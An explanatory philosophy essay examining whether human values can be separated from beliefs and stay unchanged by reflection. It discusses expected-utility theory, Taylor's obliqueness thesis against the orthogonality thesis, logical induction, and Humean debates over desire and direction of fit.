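# Whether human values can be separated from beliefs and left unchanged by reflection

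## What it would mean for values to be separate from beliefs

A common picture in philosophy and decision theory divides a person into beliefs about how the world is and basic values, which settle what the person is after. Learning corrects the beliefs and leaves the basic values alone. The picture grows out of the way people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. If she finds the fridge empty, she will stop looking there but still want a beer. Clean separation is the claim that all of a person's motivation divides into beliefs and values in this way, and that learning and reflection change only the beliefs. Whether people are really like that is much less obvious than the example suggests.

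### Beliefs, desires and values

A belief is a state that represents how things are and that should change when it does not match the world. Most beliefs are mundane. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and from then on believes it, even when not thinking about snails for days. A desire is a state that disposes a person to bring something about, and the word covers preferences and aversions as well as cravings. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares a belief to an assertion, because it is wrong if it does not match the world. A desire is more like a command, so someone who wants tea and has none has not made a mistake.

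Neither a belief nor a desire leads to much action without the other. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if that person would also rather stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out the most widely held theory of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Desire is defined partly in terms of belief on this theory, but the two can still be distinct states even if each needs the other to produce an action.

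A value is narrower than a desire because it is something a person cares about and is prepared to stand by as a guide to action. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson gives the example of a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet. The player really wants to do this but places no value on injuring the opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

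Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes a value from a mere desire. Watson tied valuing to judging good, but later called this a mistake, because a person can judge a thing good without any motivation to pursue it. In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Robbie Kubala (2017) argues that a person can also value a thing without believing it valuable. He is responding to Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing opera for its own sake requires a belief that opera is worthwhile, a susceptibility to emotions about it, a sense that these emotions are fitting, and a readiness to treat facts about opera as reasons for action. Kubala's counterexample is Rafael, who thinks professional sport worthless, moves to Munich, starts following the 2008 European Cup in the pubs, and ends up meeting all of Scheffler's conditions except the belief. If Scheffler is right, values that a person holds for their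 own sake can't be cleanly separated from beliefs, because each has a belief among its parts, whereas Kubala's view allows such values without that belief. A definition of values should leave this dispute open, and defining a value by what a person cares about and stands by does so.

People value something terminally when they value it for its own sake, and instrumentally when they value it for what it leads to. A parent usually values a child's welfare in both ways, for the child's sake and for the parent's own peace of mind. An act can also be an instance of what someone values, which is easy to mistake for a means to it. When someone holds back from yelling at a noisy drunk because she wants to be tolerant, holding back is part of being tolerant, not a means to it.

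Reflection is thinking about one's own beliefs and values, and it includes reasoning, imagining, comparing cases and hearing arguments. Some philosophers use the word more strictly, including Pranav Ambardekar, who limits it in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (2024) to reasoning about whether one's reasons are good ones. For example, a visitor to a museum of illusions reflects in this sense when she sees a cat and wonders whether to trust her eyes. He adds that people do this together as well as alone. The broad sense is more useful for discussing values, because a vivid comparison may change the values of someone who has not examined any reasons. Reflection in this broad sense does not require new facts.

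### The expected-utility sum

Decision theorists put numbers on both parts. Probability, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a person believes something, and utility measures how much the person wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes $o$, with each outcome weighted by how likely it is given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

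The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and has to decide whether to take an umbrella.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, with umbrella: 5 | dry, with umbrella: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. A change in either the forecast or the utilities could reverse that. If the chance of rain falls from 0.6 to 0.4, leaving the umbrella scores 6. If the forecast stays the same but being dry with the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry with free hands 8, leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but being dry with the umbrella is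 now a third of the way up from worst to best instead of halfway.

Writing an agent's beliefs as $P$ and its desires as $U$ assumes that the two are separate. In the best-known version of the theory, published in 1954, Leonard Savage divided the world into states, which the agent has beliefs about, and outcomes, which the agent has desires about. He then needed an axiom that finding out which state is actual never changes how the agent ranks the outcomes. Preferences described in ordinary words often violate this axiom. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of preferring lemonade to cocoa, which depends on the weather. The usual repair is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that the agent ranks "lemonade in hot weather" and the ranking no longer changes with the weather. But Savage also required preferences over every way of pairing states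 with outcomes, and these now include an impossible act that yields lemonade in hot weather on a cold day.

Savage proved that people who satisfy his axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities. His proof is not evidence that anybody satisfies them, and people's choices often differ from what the theory predicts. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 also has two functions, one for probability and one for desirability, but both apply to the same things. For Jeffrey, the desirability of something being true is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Each of those ways can itself be an uncertain prospect, so his theory doesn't need a bottom layer of outcomes that the agent wants for their own sake.

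### Three claims in one

Clean separation bundles together three claims that do not stand or fall together.

1. Beliefs and values are different kinds of state.
2. Learning facts changes beliefs without changing basic values.
3. Some basic values stay the same under any reflection.

"Basic" here means terminal, since everyone agrees that instrumental values change with the facts. Claim 1 is close to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds that action requires both a desire and a belief, and that belief alone cannot produce a desire. Any values that make claim 3 true would form a reflection-invariant core, a part of the person that no amount of learning or thinking would change.

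Claim 1 can hold while the other two fail, because things of one kind can still change things of another. The walker's utilities might shift a little with every weather report she hears, whatever its content, and never settle. This would be an odd sort of mind, but at each moment she would still have both probabilities and utilities, and they would do different jobs, so claim 1 would be true of her. Claim 2 would be false, and so would claim 3 if all her values drifted this way.

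Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the view that desires are dispositions to act, gives a more realistic case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes that someone who believes she would want to give money to poor countries if she were rational will tend to acquire a terminal desire to give. The belief produces the desire, though the two remain distinct. An opponent can reply that she must already have wanted to do whatever was rational and sees giving as an instance of it, so she has gained no new terminal desire. Whether the case refutes claim 2 depends on which account is right, and it is hard to see what observation of her would settle that.

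Either of claims 2 and 3 could also be true without the other. Learning facts might leave someone's basic values unchanged, while an hour spent imagining another person's life changes them. Or learning facts might change most of what a person values but not, say, their aversion to pain, in which case claim 2 would be false and claim 3 true. So evidence that learning changes some values, however strong, cannot show that none of them would last.

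### A student stops eating meat

Suppose a student who has always eaten meat reads an essay against it. The writer describes how pigs live on large farms, argues that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, and asks whether readers would accept the same treatment for a dog. The student thinks about it for a week and gives up meat. Philosophers have tested arguments like this in classroom experiments. The student's values could have changed, or her beliefs, or both.

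Perhaps she had always opposed cruelty but had not known how the pigs lived. In that case, her probabilities changed and her utilities did not, as with the walker who hears a better forecast. Few philosophers find this puzzling, because a reasonably rational person who has a terminal desire and comes to believe that something would serve it will form an instrumental desire for that thing. She might abstain as a means of reducing suffering, or because abstaining is a way of refusing to take part in cruelty. These reasons would lead her to act differently if she found out that her purchases had no effect on any farm, but in both cases she already held the value.

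Perhaps she gained a value instead. Suppose she grew up next to a pig farm and already knew everything in the description, including that the pigs suffered, but didn't care. Now their suffering matters to her for its own sake. People certainly acquire terminal desires during their lives, such as wanting the Columbus Blue Jackets to win, but it is harder to say whether an argument can produce one.

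Another possible description is that she found out what she had valued all along. For years she had looked away from livestock lorries, felt that it was right to feel bad about them, and crossed the road to avoid the butcher's window, but she would have said that animals did not matter to her. Rafael is in a similar position until someone points out how much he cares about football. On this description, her values stayed the same, and she changed a belief about herself, not about pigs.

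Her case challenges clean separation only if she gained a new value, and how serious the challenge is depends on what caused the gain. If the facts about farms gave her the value, claim 2 is false. If the comparison with the dog gave it to her without any new facts, claim 2 could still be true, but reflection has changed the part of her that it was supposed to leave alone. Neither case would refute claim 3, because some other value of hers might be permanently fixed.

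The student's own account of the week will not settle which description is true, because people can be wrong about their reasons. Ambardekar recounts a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people judging stockings chose those at the right end of the row four times as often as those at the left, and explained the choice by the knit or the workmanship. Kubala proposes a more informative test. Someone who values a thing only instrumentally would give it up without a sense of loss if she could get the same good in another way. So one could offer the student pork from a farm where pigs live well and see whether she minds. But this would show at most whether she values abstaining for its own sake now, not when she began to. Without signs from before the essay, like the lorries and the butcher's window, it is hard to tell whether she discovered a value she already had or formed a new one and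 came to believe she had always held it.

One can also easily defend claim 2, whatever happens, by saying that the student always valued doing what is right and the essay only taught her what that was. This resembles the repair for lemonade, but it makes the value vaguer instead of making the outcome more specific. If the value is vague enough, any change counts as a change of belief, and claim 2 no longer rules anything out. Claim 2 is therefore worth testing only for values specific enough to have guided her before she read the essay.

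The answer matters for ethics because respecting, aggregating or extrapolating someone's values presupposes that the person has definite values. A friend cooking for the student a month before she read the essay could serve her pork with a clear conscience if her later value was new, but perhaps not if she had held it all along. Aggregation requires a definite value from each person, in addition to the better-known problem that there is no fixed rate of exchange between one person's utility and another's. Extrapolation depends most on the assumption, because asking what the student would want if she knew more and had thought for longer requires holding something of hers fixed while the rest improves. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the researcher Jessica Taylor (2024) doubts that people divide into a part that changes on reflection and a part that does not. If Taylor is right, two equally careful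 ways of informing the student could leave her wanting different things, and her original values might not favour either.

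## The argument that human values do not separate from beliefs

Taylor's doubts about clean separation in humans grew out of a debate about machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, this debate's term for a terminal value. The standard example is a brilliant machine that cares only about making paperclips. It is natural to picture such a machine as a reasoning part plus a goal part, and to suppose that an engineer could replace either without changing the other. If humans were built this way, clean separation would be true of them. Taylor argues that people have no such goal part, or at least none that anyone can identify.

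### Orthogonal, diagonal and oblique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form is that building an intelligent agent with a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to pursue the goal. Taylor reads the strong form as a claim about the length of computer programs. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something and $c$ is a constant, then

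$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c$$

This fails when the intelligence and the goal share parts, because the same code can then serve both. A mind that understands the world by comparing it with mathematical structures could value those structures with little extra code, whereas an animal that can't do mathematics will not care about an elegant proof. The weak form is compatible with this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that arguments about possible minds aim to show only that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible.

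Taylor calls a part of an agent orthogonal if it is basically independent of intelligence. A diagonal part converges to one point as intelligence grows, so agents who start out different end up alike. Beliefs about arithmetic are roughly diagonal, since anyone who calculates carefully enough gets the same sums. An oblique part also changes as the agent becomes more intelligent, but two agents may change in different ways and never agree. Her obliqueness thesis is that agents tend to have oblique parts and do not divide neatly into orthogonal values and diagonal beliefs. It also rejects the idea, which she takes from the philosopher Nick Land, that final goals are diagonal. She guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees off diagonal, while a commenter under her essay suspected sixty. Nobody has defined the angle, and Taylor admits that she does not know what question she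 is answering with her number.

Evidence for obliqueness can come from comparing different minds or from following one mind over time. Mathematicians value proofs and dogs do not, but this difference would exist even if no mathematician's values ever changed. The claim that values separate cleanly from beliefs is about what happens within one person, so only evidence from following one mind over time tests it directly.

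### Four premises about human brains

Taylor names her argument about people the argument from brain messiness. It has four premises:

1. The brain does not consist of a belief compartment and a value compartment.
2. The parts of the brain that look most like values may hold estimates that experience revises.
3. People form the values they act on partly through language, and new facts and reflection change what people say and think in language.
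4. Whatever language and reflection leave unchanged depends on the picture of the world that evolution gave people, which is unlikely to fit the world that physics describes.

She concludes that humans lack identifiable values of the kind the orthogonality thesis requires. This is weaker than claiming that no such values exist, because they could exist without being identifiable.

For premise 1, Taylor relies on the fact that brain regions connect in ways nobody fully understands. But tangled connections don't show that values and beliefs are inseparable. A word processor can store a document's text and formatting mixed together in one file, and the user can still change the font without changing a word. Separate compartments would not guarantee stable values either. In a later discussion, Taylor imagined a mind with a simple module that scores possible futures, while its other modules grow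 more intelligent, develop their own drives and work around the scores. The scoring module never changes, but it no longer explains what the mind does.

Premise 2 relies on a comparison with deep Q-learning, a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program learns to estimate how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation, and stores these estimates in a neural network. Such an estimate looks like a preference, but it also contains information about the world. For example, if someone's favourite café closes, walking down its street becomes less attractive to her, though she likes coffee as much as before.

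Taylor (2025), in *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals*, works through a small example. An agent is in a state called "start" and can move to "left" or "right", where it then stays for good. It gives each state $s$ a value $V(s)$, which must equal the best expected value that it can reach by its next action $a$:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} t(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

Here $t$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. Suppose "left" is worth 3 and "right" is worth 5. Then "start" must be worth 5. Raising "right" to 8 also raises "start" to 8, but raising "start" alone would value it above anything the agent can get from there. So the value of "start" follows from the facts and the values of "left" and "right", which can be set freely. An observer can work out that the agent's real goals concern only "left" and "right", but this takes some analysis even with three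 states, and it gets harder when states form loops. Taylor suggests that a mouse's brain may hold something like $V$ and no separate record of final goals.

This supports the claim that human values are hard to identify. But the example still contains both free and derived values, even though nothing in the agent marks which are which. In a brain, the free part might be the reward signal that trains the estimates. Premise 2 gives no reason to think this signal changes when a person reflects, so Taylor needs premise 4 to exclude it.

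Taylor's evidence for premise 3 is that reflection on morality easily changes the values people express and act on. She mentions the case of Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his arguments about animals and world poverty. She also observes that people can switch between calling selfishness and altruism their terminal value while behaving much the same. The first observation suggests that words affect the part of a person that decides what to do, but the second suggests that people can relabel their motives without changing them. Taylor considers the objection that language is mostly an effect of values, and answers that there seems to be feedback from language to the parts of the brain that choose actions. The student's change of diet is an example of such feedback, whether or not a terminal value changed.

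Premise 4 concerns the remaining drives, such as hunger and the wish for social acceptance. Evolution shaped these drives in creatures that knew no physics, and Taylor doubts that there is a satisfactory way to carry them over when a person's ontology, the set of things they picture the world as being made of, changes. A critic can reply that people reinterpret their goals as faithfully as they can. For example, nobody stopped wanting to be warm on learning that heat is the motion of molecules. Taylor would have to show that other values are harder to carry over than the desire for warmth.

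### How thinking alone could change a value

If reflection changes values without supplying new facts, thinking itself must cause the change. Taylor suggests that people who think more notice more symmetries, meaning that they find no difference they can defend between things they have treated differently. They then adjust their values to fit. If the student cares about dogs but not pigs, and can find no difference between them that justifies this, she changes what she cares about. One of Taylor's own examples is the belief that a person survives only if the same atoms do, which people may give up when they consider that atoms of one kind are interchangeable.

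Another of her examples is that people are too cautious about bets for any plausible utility function. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a woman would refuse a coin toss that either loses her £100 or wins her £110, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility and each extra pound matters less to her than the last, then winning £110 must add less utility than losing £100 takes away. Writing $u'(w)$ for the worth of one more pound to her when she has $w$ pounds, it follows that

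$$u'(w+110) < \tfrac{10}{11}\,u'(w-100)$$

So each time she becomes £210 richer, the value she places on an extra pound falls by at least an eleventh. After fifty such steps, when she is £10,500 richer, she values an extra pound less than a hundredth as much as she did at the start. Hardly anyone cares so little about more money after gaining that amount. If she follows this calculation, the arithmetic alone gives her a reason to accept more small bets.

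Noticing a symmetry gives a person a reason to revise their values but doesn't determine which ones should change. The student could become consistent by ceasing to care about dogs, and the cautious woman could keep refusing bets and decide that expected utility is the wrong standard. Two people might notice the same symmetry and end up with values that differ more than before, as we would expect from an oblique part.

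Taylor doubts that such changes can be described as new beliefs added to a constant set of values. But the student's change, at least, can be described that way if she already cared about any creature that suffers. Taylor's argument depends on there being people who held no such general value beforehand, and her evidence that there are many is weak. She says the unintuitive views on her list are more common among people who have thought about them longer, but she cites no survey, and people who already find such views attractive may spend more time thinking about them.

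### Logical induction

Taylor's other supporting argument uses a mathematical model of a reasoner with limited time. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't describe someone who changes her mind only because she has thought for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), which Taylor co-wrote, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and refines these probabilities as it runs for longer.

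*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) introduces logical induction as a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. A growing number of computer programs trade the shares while a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true. Very roughly, the reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

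Suppose the market priced "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for thousands of distant digits that nobody had calculated. About a tenth of these statements would turn out true, so a program could profit steadily by selling shares in all of them. Preventing this requires the price to fall towards 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digits.

Some statements are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor disprove them. The theorem prover never settles these, but the prices of other statements still constrain their prices. If a statement and its negation both cost 60 cents, a program could sell one share of each for $1.20 and owe only $1, because exactly one of the two is true. Prices of 70 and 30 cents, or 40 and 60, leave no such profit.

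Garrabrant and colleagues proved that within any one inductor, the price of an undecidable statement eventually settles strictly between 0 and 1. But differently constructed inductors can settle at different prices. Before a price settles, it keeps moving as the trading programs find connections with other statements, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. An inductor's price for such a statement is therefore oblique, meaning that more thinking changes it but does not lead all inductors to the same answer.

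Taylor extends this to values by supposing that the formal language includes a symbol for utility. The inductor would then assign utilities to outcomes, and these would become more consistent over time, but not all inductors would converge on the same ones. She adds that several combinations of beliefs and values often fit the same behaviour, so it would be hard to limit such changes to beliefs.

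A defender of the Humean theory of motivation can object that opinions about utility are still only opinions. An inductor that rates an outcome highly does not desire it unless something makes the inductor act on the rating. One might also object that thinking does leave part of each inductor unchanged, namely its original arrangement of trading programs. But Taylor reports that her colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to recast logical induction as ordinary updating from a fixed starting opinion, so this arrangement does not seem to work like a set of basic values. The algorithm is far too slow for any brain to run. It shows that a state can respond to thinking without converging on one common answer, but it does not show whether human values are such states.

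### Replies to Taylor

One commenter objected that weak orthogonality still holds despite these arguments, meaning that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still reach any coherent set of goals by some path if the goals fit a realistic picture of the world. Taylor mainly targets the strong form, and the argument about brains does not depend on refuting the weak one, because minds with fixed goals could be possible even if no human has one.

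A later essay, *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, contains evidence against this argument. Intelligent people sometimes pursue goals they know are harmful, and an addict may use all his ingenuity to get drugs without wanting them any less. This is good evidence that some desires resist argument, but weaker evidence that values do, because many addicts do not endorse their craving, much as Watson's squash player does not endorse his urge to hit his opponent.

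Taylor replied under that essay that human moral reasoning suggests non-orthogonality but is a "conceptually tricky case", and offered a clearer one. A program that learns to play the video game Minecraft fails in practice if it is rewarded only for beating the game. It does much better if it is also rewarded for intermediate steps such as exploring and gathering resources. For programs that learn this way, some goals produce more capable agents than others. Taylor now suspects that orthogonality holds for almost no designs, but allows that it may hold for some. The Minecraft case compares programs trained on different goals, so it counts against strong orthogonality. It does not bear on premise 3, because it does not show one agent's goals changing as it thinks.

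The longest exchange under the original essay was with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on the philosophy of AI. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had recognised similar complications early on, in extrapolated volition, his proposal for extrapolating people's values. On that view, changes in values on reflection are unsurprising. Taylor answered that extrapolated volition treats the extrapolated values as a definite object, but a reasoner would be uncertain about them, and logical induction leaves some of its answers open even in the limit.

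Dai then asked whether she meant that people's real values are their present ones, and that no superintelligence could share them. She replied, "Close". She thinks that existing human values can't be matched with a superintelligence, but that people still have preferences about becoming modestly more intelligent and could proceed one step at a time. This answer partly concedes that values can be cleanly separated from beliefs, because a person who can judge whether the next step is an improvement must have some values definite enough to judge it by, even if those values last only until the following step.

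Dai's most damaging objection was that Taylor's failure to find a satisfactory way of translating values into a new ontology is very weak evidence that none exists, since someone may yet discover a general method. Taylor replied that new theories in physics have not simply added detail to old ones, so any translation must distort something, and that choosing which distortion is smallest itself looks like a preference. She also described her claim as a falsifiable bet. She has some reason to believe that agents do not generally divide into orthogonal and diagonal parts, so she will work on that assumption, and others can refute it by finding a division. That is a sensible way to choose a research topic, but it gives others little reason to accept the assumption. Dai is right that a failed search proves little unless it was thorough.

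In a more recent discussion, a critic predicted that practically everyone would keep certain values after reflection, including opposition to torturing or killing sentient beings in all but exceptional cases. Taylor thought it very hard to make such predictions about people who had done far more thinking than anyone today. Neither had data, but Taylor's rough guess was that humans would, more likely than not, fail to agree on a ban on killing.

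### Separation by effort

*Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay by the AI company Conjecture, starts from a similar view of people but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It opens with people's tendency to reject evidence from political opponents. The usual explanation keeps beliefs and values separate and treats such behaviour as bias, or noise on top of a rational design. Conjecture objects that the model then needs another correction for every newly discovered bias, and proposes that beliefs, values and ways of deciding are entangled from the start. People can still build separate beliefs and values for a particular purpose, but this takes time and effort, and the result is only locally consistent, so it may clash with their other motivations.

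The essay describes a man who has an idea for a software tool. A colleague asks what it is for and whether building it is the best use of his time. The man is defensive at first because his estimate of the tool is mixed up with his fondness for his own ideas. If he accepts that the conversation may feel bad and sets that fondness aside, he can weigh the colleague's points as evidence.

This example plausibly describes ordinary self-discipline, but it shows a value distorting a belief, while Claim 2 of clean separation is about the effect of beliefs on values. The man may like his own ideas just as much at the end. The complaint about endless corrections is also weaker than it looks, because a model with many corrections at least predicts particular errors, while the claim that values and beliefs are "entangled" predicts hardly any.

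Even so, the proposal offers a way to separate values from beliefs, which Taylor's essay lacks. The student could write down how much she cares about an animal's suffering and, separately, how much she thinks pigs suffer, then combine the two to decide what to eat. For that decision, she would have beliefs and values in the sense that decision theory requires. But she would have produced them by reflecting, so they could not be a core unaffected by reflection, and she might write down something different on another day.

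### What would refute each premise

The argument does not depend equally on its four premises. Its conclusion could hold without premise 1, because reflection might still change the values held in a neatly divided brain. Premise 4 is essential, since the conclusion is false if people can identify a value that withstands reflection and applies to the real world.

1. Neuroscientists would refute premise 1 if they found circuits that hold what a person wants for its own sake, and could alter them without altering the person's factual beliefs. Finding that different regions are active in believing and wanting would not be enough, because the regions might continually rewrite each other.
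2. Premise 2 contains a "may", which makes it hard to refute. It would take evidence that the brain's response to some outcomes stays equally strong whatever the person learns about where those outcomes lead.
3. An experiment could count against premise 3 by giving moral arguments to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. The premise would be in trouble if the arguments changed only what people said they valued, or changed their behaviour only by teaching them facts. A stroke patient who lost her language and kept her values would not refute it, since she might have used language to form them.
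4. A single counterexample would refute premise 4. The obvious candidate is the aversion to one's own pain, because a person in pain needs no theory of matter to know what she wants to stop.

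## Belief and desire as two kinds of mental state

Even if Taylor is right that the brain has no separate compartments for beliefs and values, the two could still be different kinds of state, as claim 1 of clean separation requires. The classic defence of claim 1 comes from David Hume, who wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". A person can use reasoning to find out how to get what she wants, but it will move her only if she already wants something. Hume thought of a belief as a kind of copy of how things are, which can be inaccurate, but he thought no fact could contradict a desire because a desire copies nothing.

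*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) gives the modern version, on which someone with no desires would never be more inclined to do one thing than another. Lewis considers a philosopher voting on a job appointment. Neiss is an old friend and a pleasant colleague, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly chooses Meane because he believes that this would be good, all things considered. His belief seems to have overcome all his desires, but Lewis replies that he also desires to hire the best candidate. This desire is cold, because he takes no pleasure in the prospect, but cold desires can also move people to act.

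The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Holton (2009) points out in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that if "desire" covers anything that gets a person to act, every action involves a desire by definition. Humeans therefore need an independent account of what a desire is.

### Direction of fit

Many Humeans look for this account in the different directions of fit of beliefs and desires. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record.

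Michael Smith tried to turn this contrast into a claim about causes. On his account, someone who believes the window is shut tends to lose that belief when the window looks open to her. If she wants the window shut, that desire tends to persist, and it disposes her to get up and shut it.

There are counterexamples for both beliefs and desires. Some beliefs persist despite contrary appearances. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds the case of a teacher who draws two equal lines on the board, puts arrowheads on them that make them look unequal, and still believes that they are equal. Some desires disappear when the facts don't match them. Sobel and Copp describe Sue, who supports the San Francisco 49ers until they start losing and then wants some other team to win.

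The obvious way for Smith to handle the driver and the teacher is to say that a belief disappears when the person has a contrary perception that she takes to be accurate. But taking a perception to be accurate is a belief, so Smith would be using belief to define belief. Sobel and Copp think that every version of the account either is circular in this way or gets cases wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define belief and desire without already relying on either concept. It is much weaker evidence against claim 1, because two things can differ even if nobody can define the difference without mentioning one of them. Sobel and Copp accept that different standards apply to belief and desire.

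Sue's case matters more for claim 2, which says that learning doesn't change basic values. Sobel and Copp argue that she can satisfy any wish to be on the winning side only by actually wanting a particular team to win, so that wish can't be all she wants, and that she loses her desire for the team to win when she learns the score. If she wanted the 49ers to win for its own sake, learning a fact has removed a terminal desire. Few people would call that desire one of her values, though, because she doesn't keep it when the team is losing.

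*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) uses direction of fit to argue that every action done for a reason needs a desire. Someone who acts for a reason has a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must change to match, and any such state is a desire, in a sense broad enough to include hopes and wishes.

This argument does not rule out that reasoning from beliefs alone produced the desire, or that the desire and the belief are a single state with both directions of fit. Philip Pettit objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had missed the central issue between Humeans and their opponents.

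### Reasoning from one desire to another

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, takes up the question of where desires come from. He divides the Humean theory into two principles:

- **Action.** Every action needs a desire, and the only other mental state it needs is a belief about how to get what one desires.
- **Reasoning.** A person can change a desire by reasoning only if a desire is among the premises of the reasoning.

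Smith's version has no equivalent of the reasoning principle. Sinhababu adds it because reason would look more like the master of the passions than their slave if people could reason their way to new desires from beliefs alone. He claims only that the two principles are true of human beings, and allows that other possible minds might work differently.

A Humean who accepts the reasoning principle can agree that reflection changes many desires. If the student who gave up meat had always opposed cruelty, her reasoning gave her a new desire to avoid pork, but it started from a desire she already had. If that earlier desire also came from reasoning, that reasoning started from a still earlier desire, and so on back to desires that no reasoning produced. A Humean can say that these are her basic desires, and that reflection changes only the desires that depend on them.

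The principle does not quite guarantee this, because it requires a desire among the premises but does not limit which desires the reasoning can produce. Someone who wants to have something to live for might reason her way to caring about wild birds for their own sake, which would be a new terminal desire. To exclude this, a Humean has to add that reasoning produces only desires for means to, or instances of, what the person already wants.

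The principle also doesn't cover changes that happen without reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal on which a baby who is regularly fed and changed after its mother appears comes to want her presence for its own sake, by association. Imagination can also affect desires. Sinhababu repeats Hume's story of Themistocles, who had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians heard only that the plan was advantageous but unjust, and voted unanimously against it. Hume suspected that they might have voted differently if they could have pictured the burning ships and the raids to follow, because vivid images strengthen a desire. Imagining is reflection in the broad sense, so reflection could change which basic desire a person acts on without violating Sinhababu's principle.

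The main test of the principle is a case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, only vaguely aware of poverty elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung disease and whose employers use violence to keep out unions. She is shocked and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks she need not have had any earlier desire to relieve suffering, because becoming vividly aware of the workers' situation was enough to motivate her.

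Sinhababu takes her shock as evidence that she already had an aversion to other people's suffering, because people feel dismay when they learn that something they are averse to is more common than they thought. Darwall objects that someone with such a desire would have thought about suffering before. Sinhababu answers that he strongly desires that his mother not be harmed, yet on most days he doesn't think about it, because nothing suggests she is in danger. He also imagines a man called Pinkerton, who sees the same film, understands it just as well, and looks for a summer job helping the company break the union.

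Pinkerton's case shows that the facts alone do not settle what a viewer will want. But Darwall could agree, because he thinks people also differ in imagination and sensitivity, and Sinhababu concedes in a footnote that an opponent could describe Pinkerton as lacking something other than a desire. Roberta feels her shock during the film, just when Darwall thinks she acquires the new desire, so the shock can't show whether the desire was there first. Better evidence would come from her earlier life, for example that she had always been upset when someone was hurt in front of her.

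Sinhababu's argument ultimately rests on simplicity. Both sides accept that hunger and thirst are desires and that reasoning does not create them. If such desires can also explain Roberta, he sees no need for a second way of producing motivation. He also ties desire to particular feelings, which partly answers the worry about cold desires. A teacher who has promised to mark his students' papers by morning hears about a party, but stays in because he "has to", not because he wants to. Sinhababu explains this as an aversion to breaking the promise. He predicts that the teacher will feel anxious if he might fail and relieved if someone releases him from the promise, just as a person surrounded by bees feels anxiety and then relief. Someone moved by a positive desire would feel disappointment and delight instead. A person who reliably kept promises without ever having such feelings would be a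 problem for this explanation.

### Nagel's motivated desires and McDowell's virtuous person

Thomas Nagel accepts that every action involves a desire but denies that every chain of reasoning has to start with one. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) he separates desires that come over people, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which people have because of a reason they have recognised. When a hungry man finds nothing to eat in the fridge and wants to go shopping, his hunger explains this motivated desire. But Nagel thinks a motivated desire doesn't have to come from another desire. If a woman realises that she will need to speak Italian next year, this can be enough to make her want to start learning now. On Nagel's view, her desire results from seeing a reason to learn, so it can't explain why she saw that reason.

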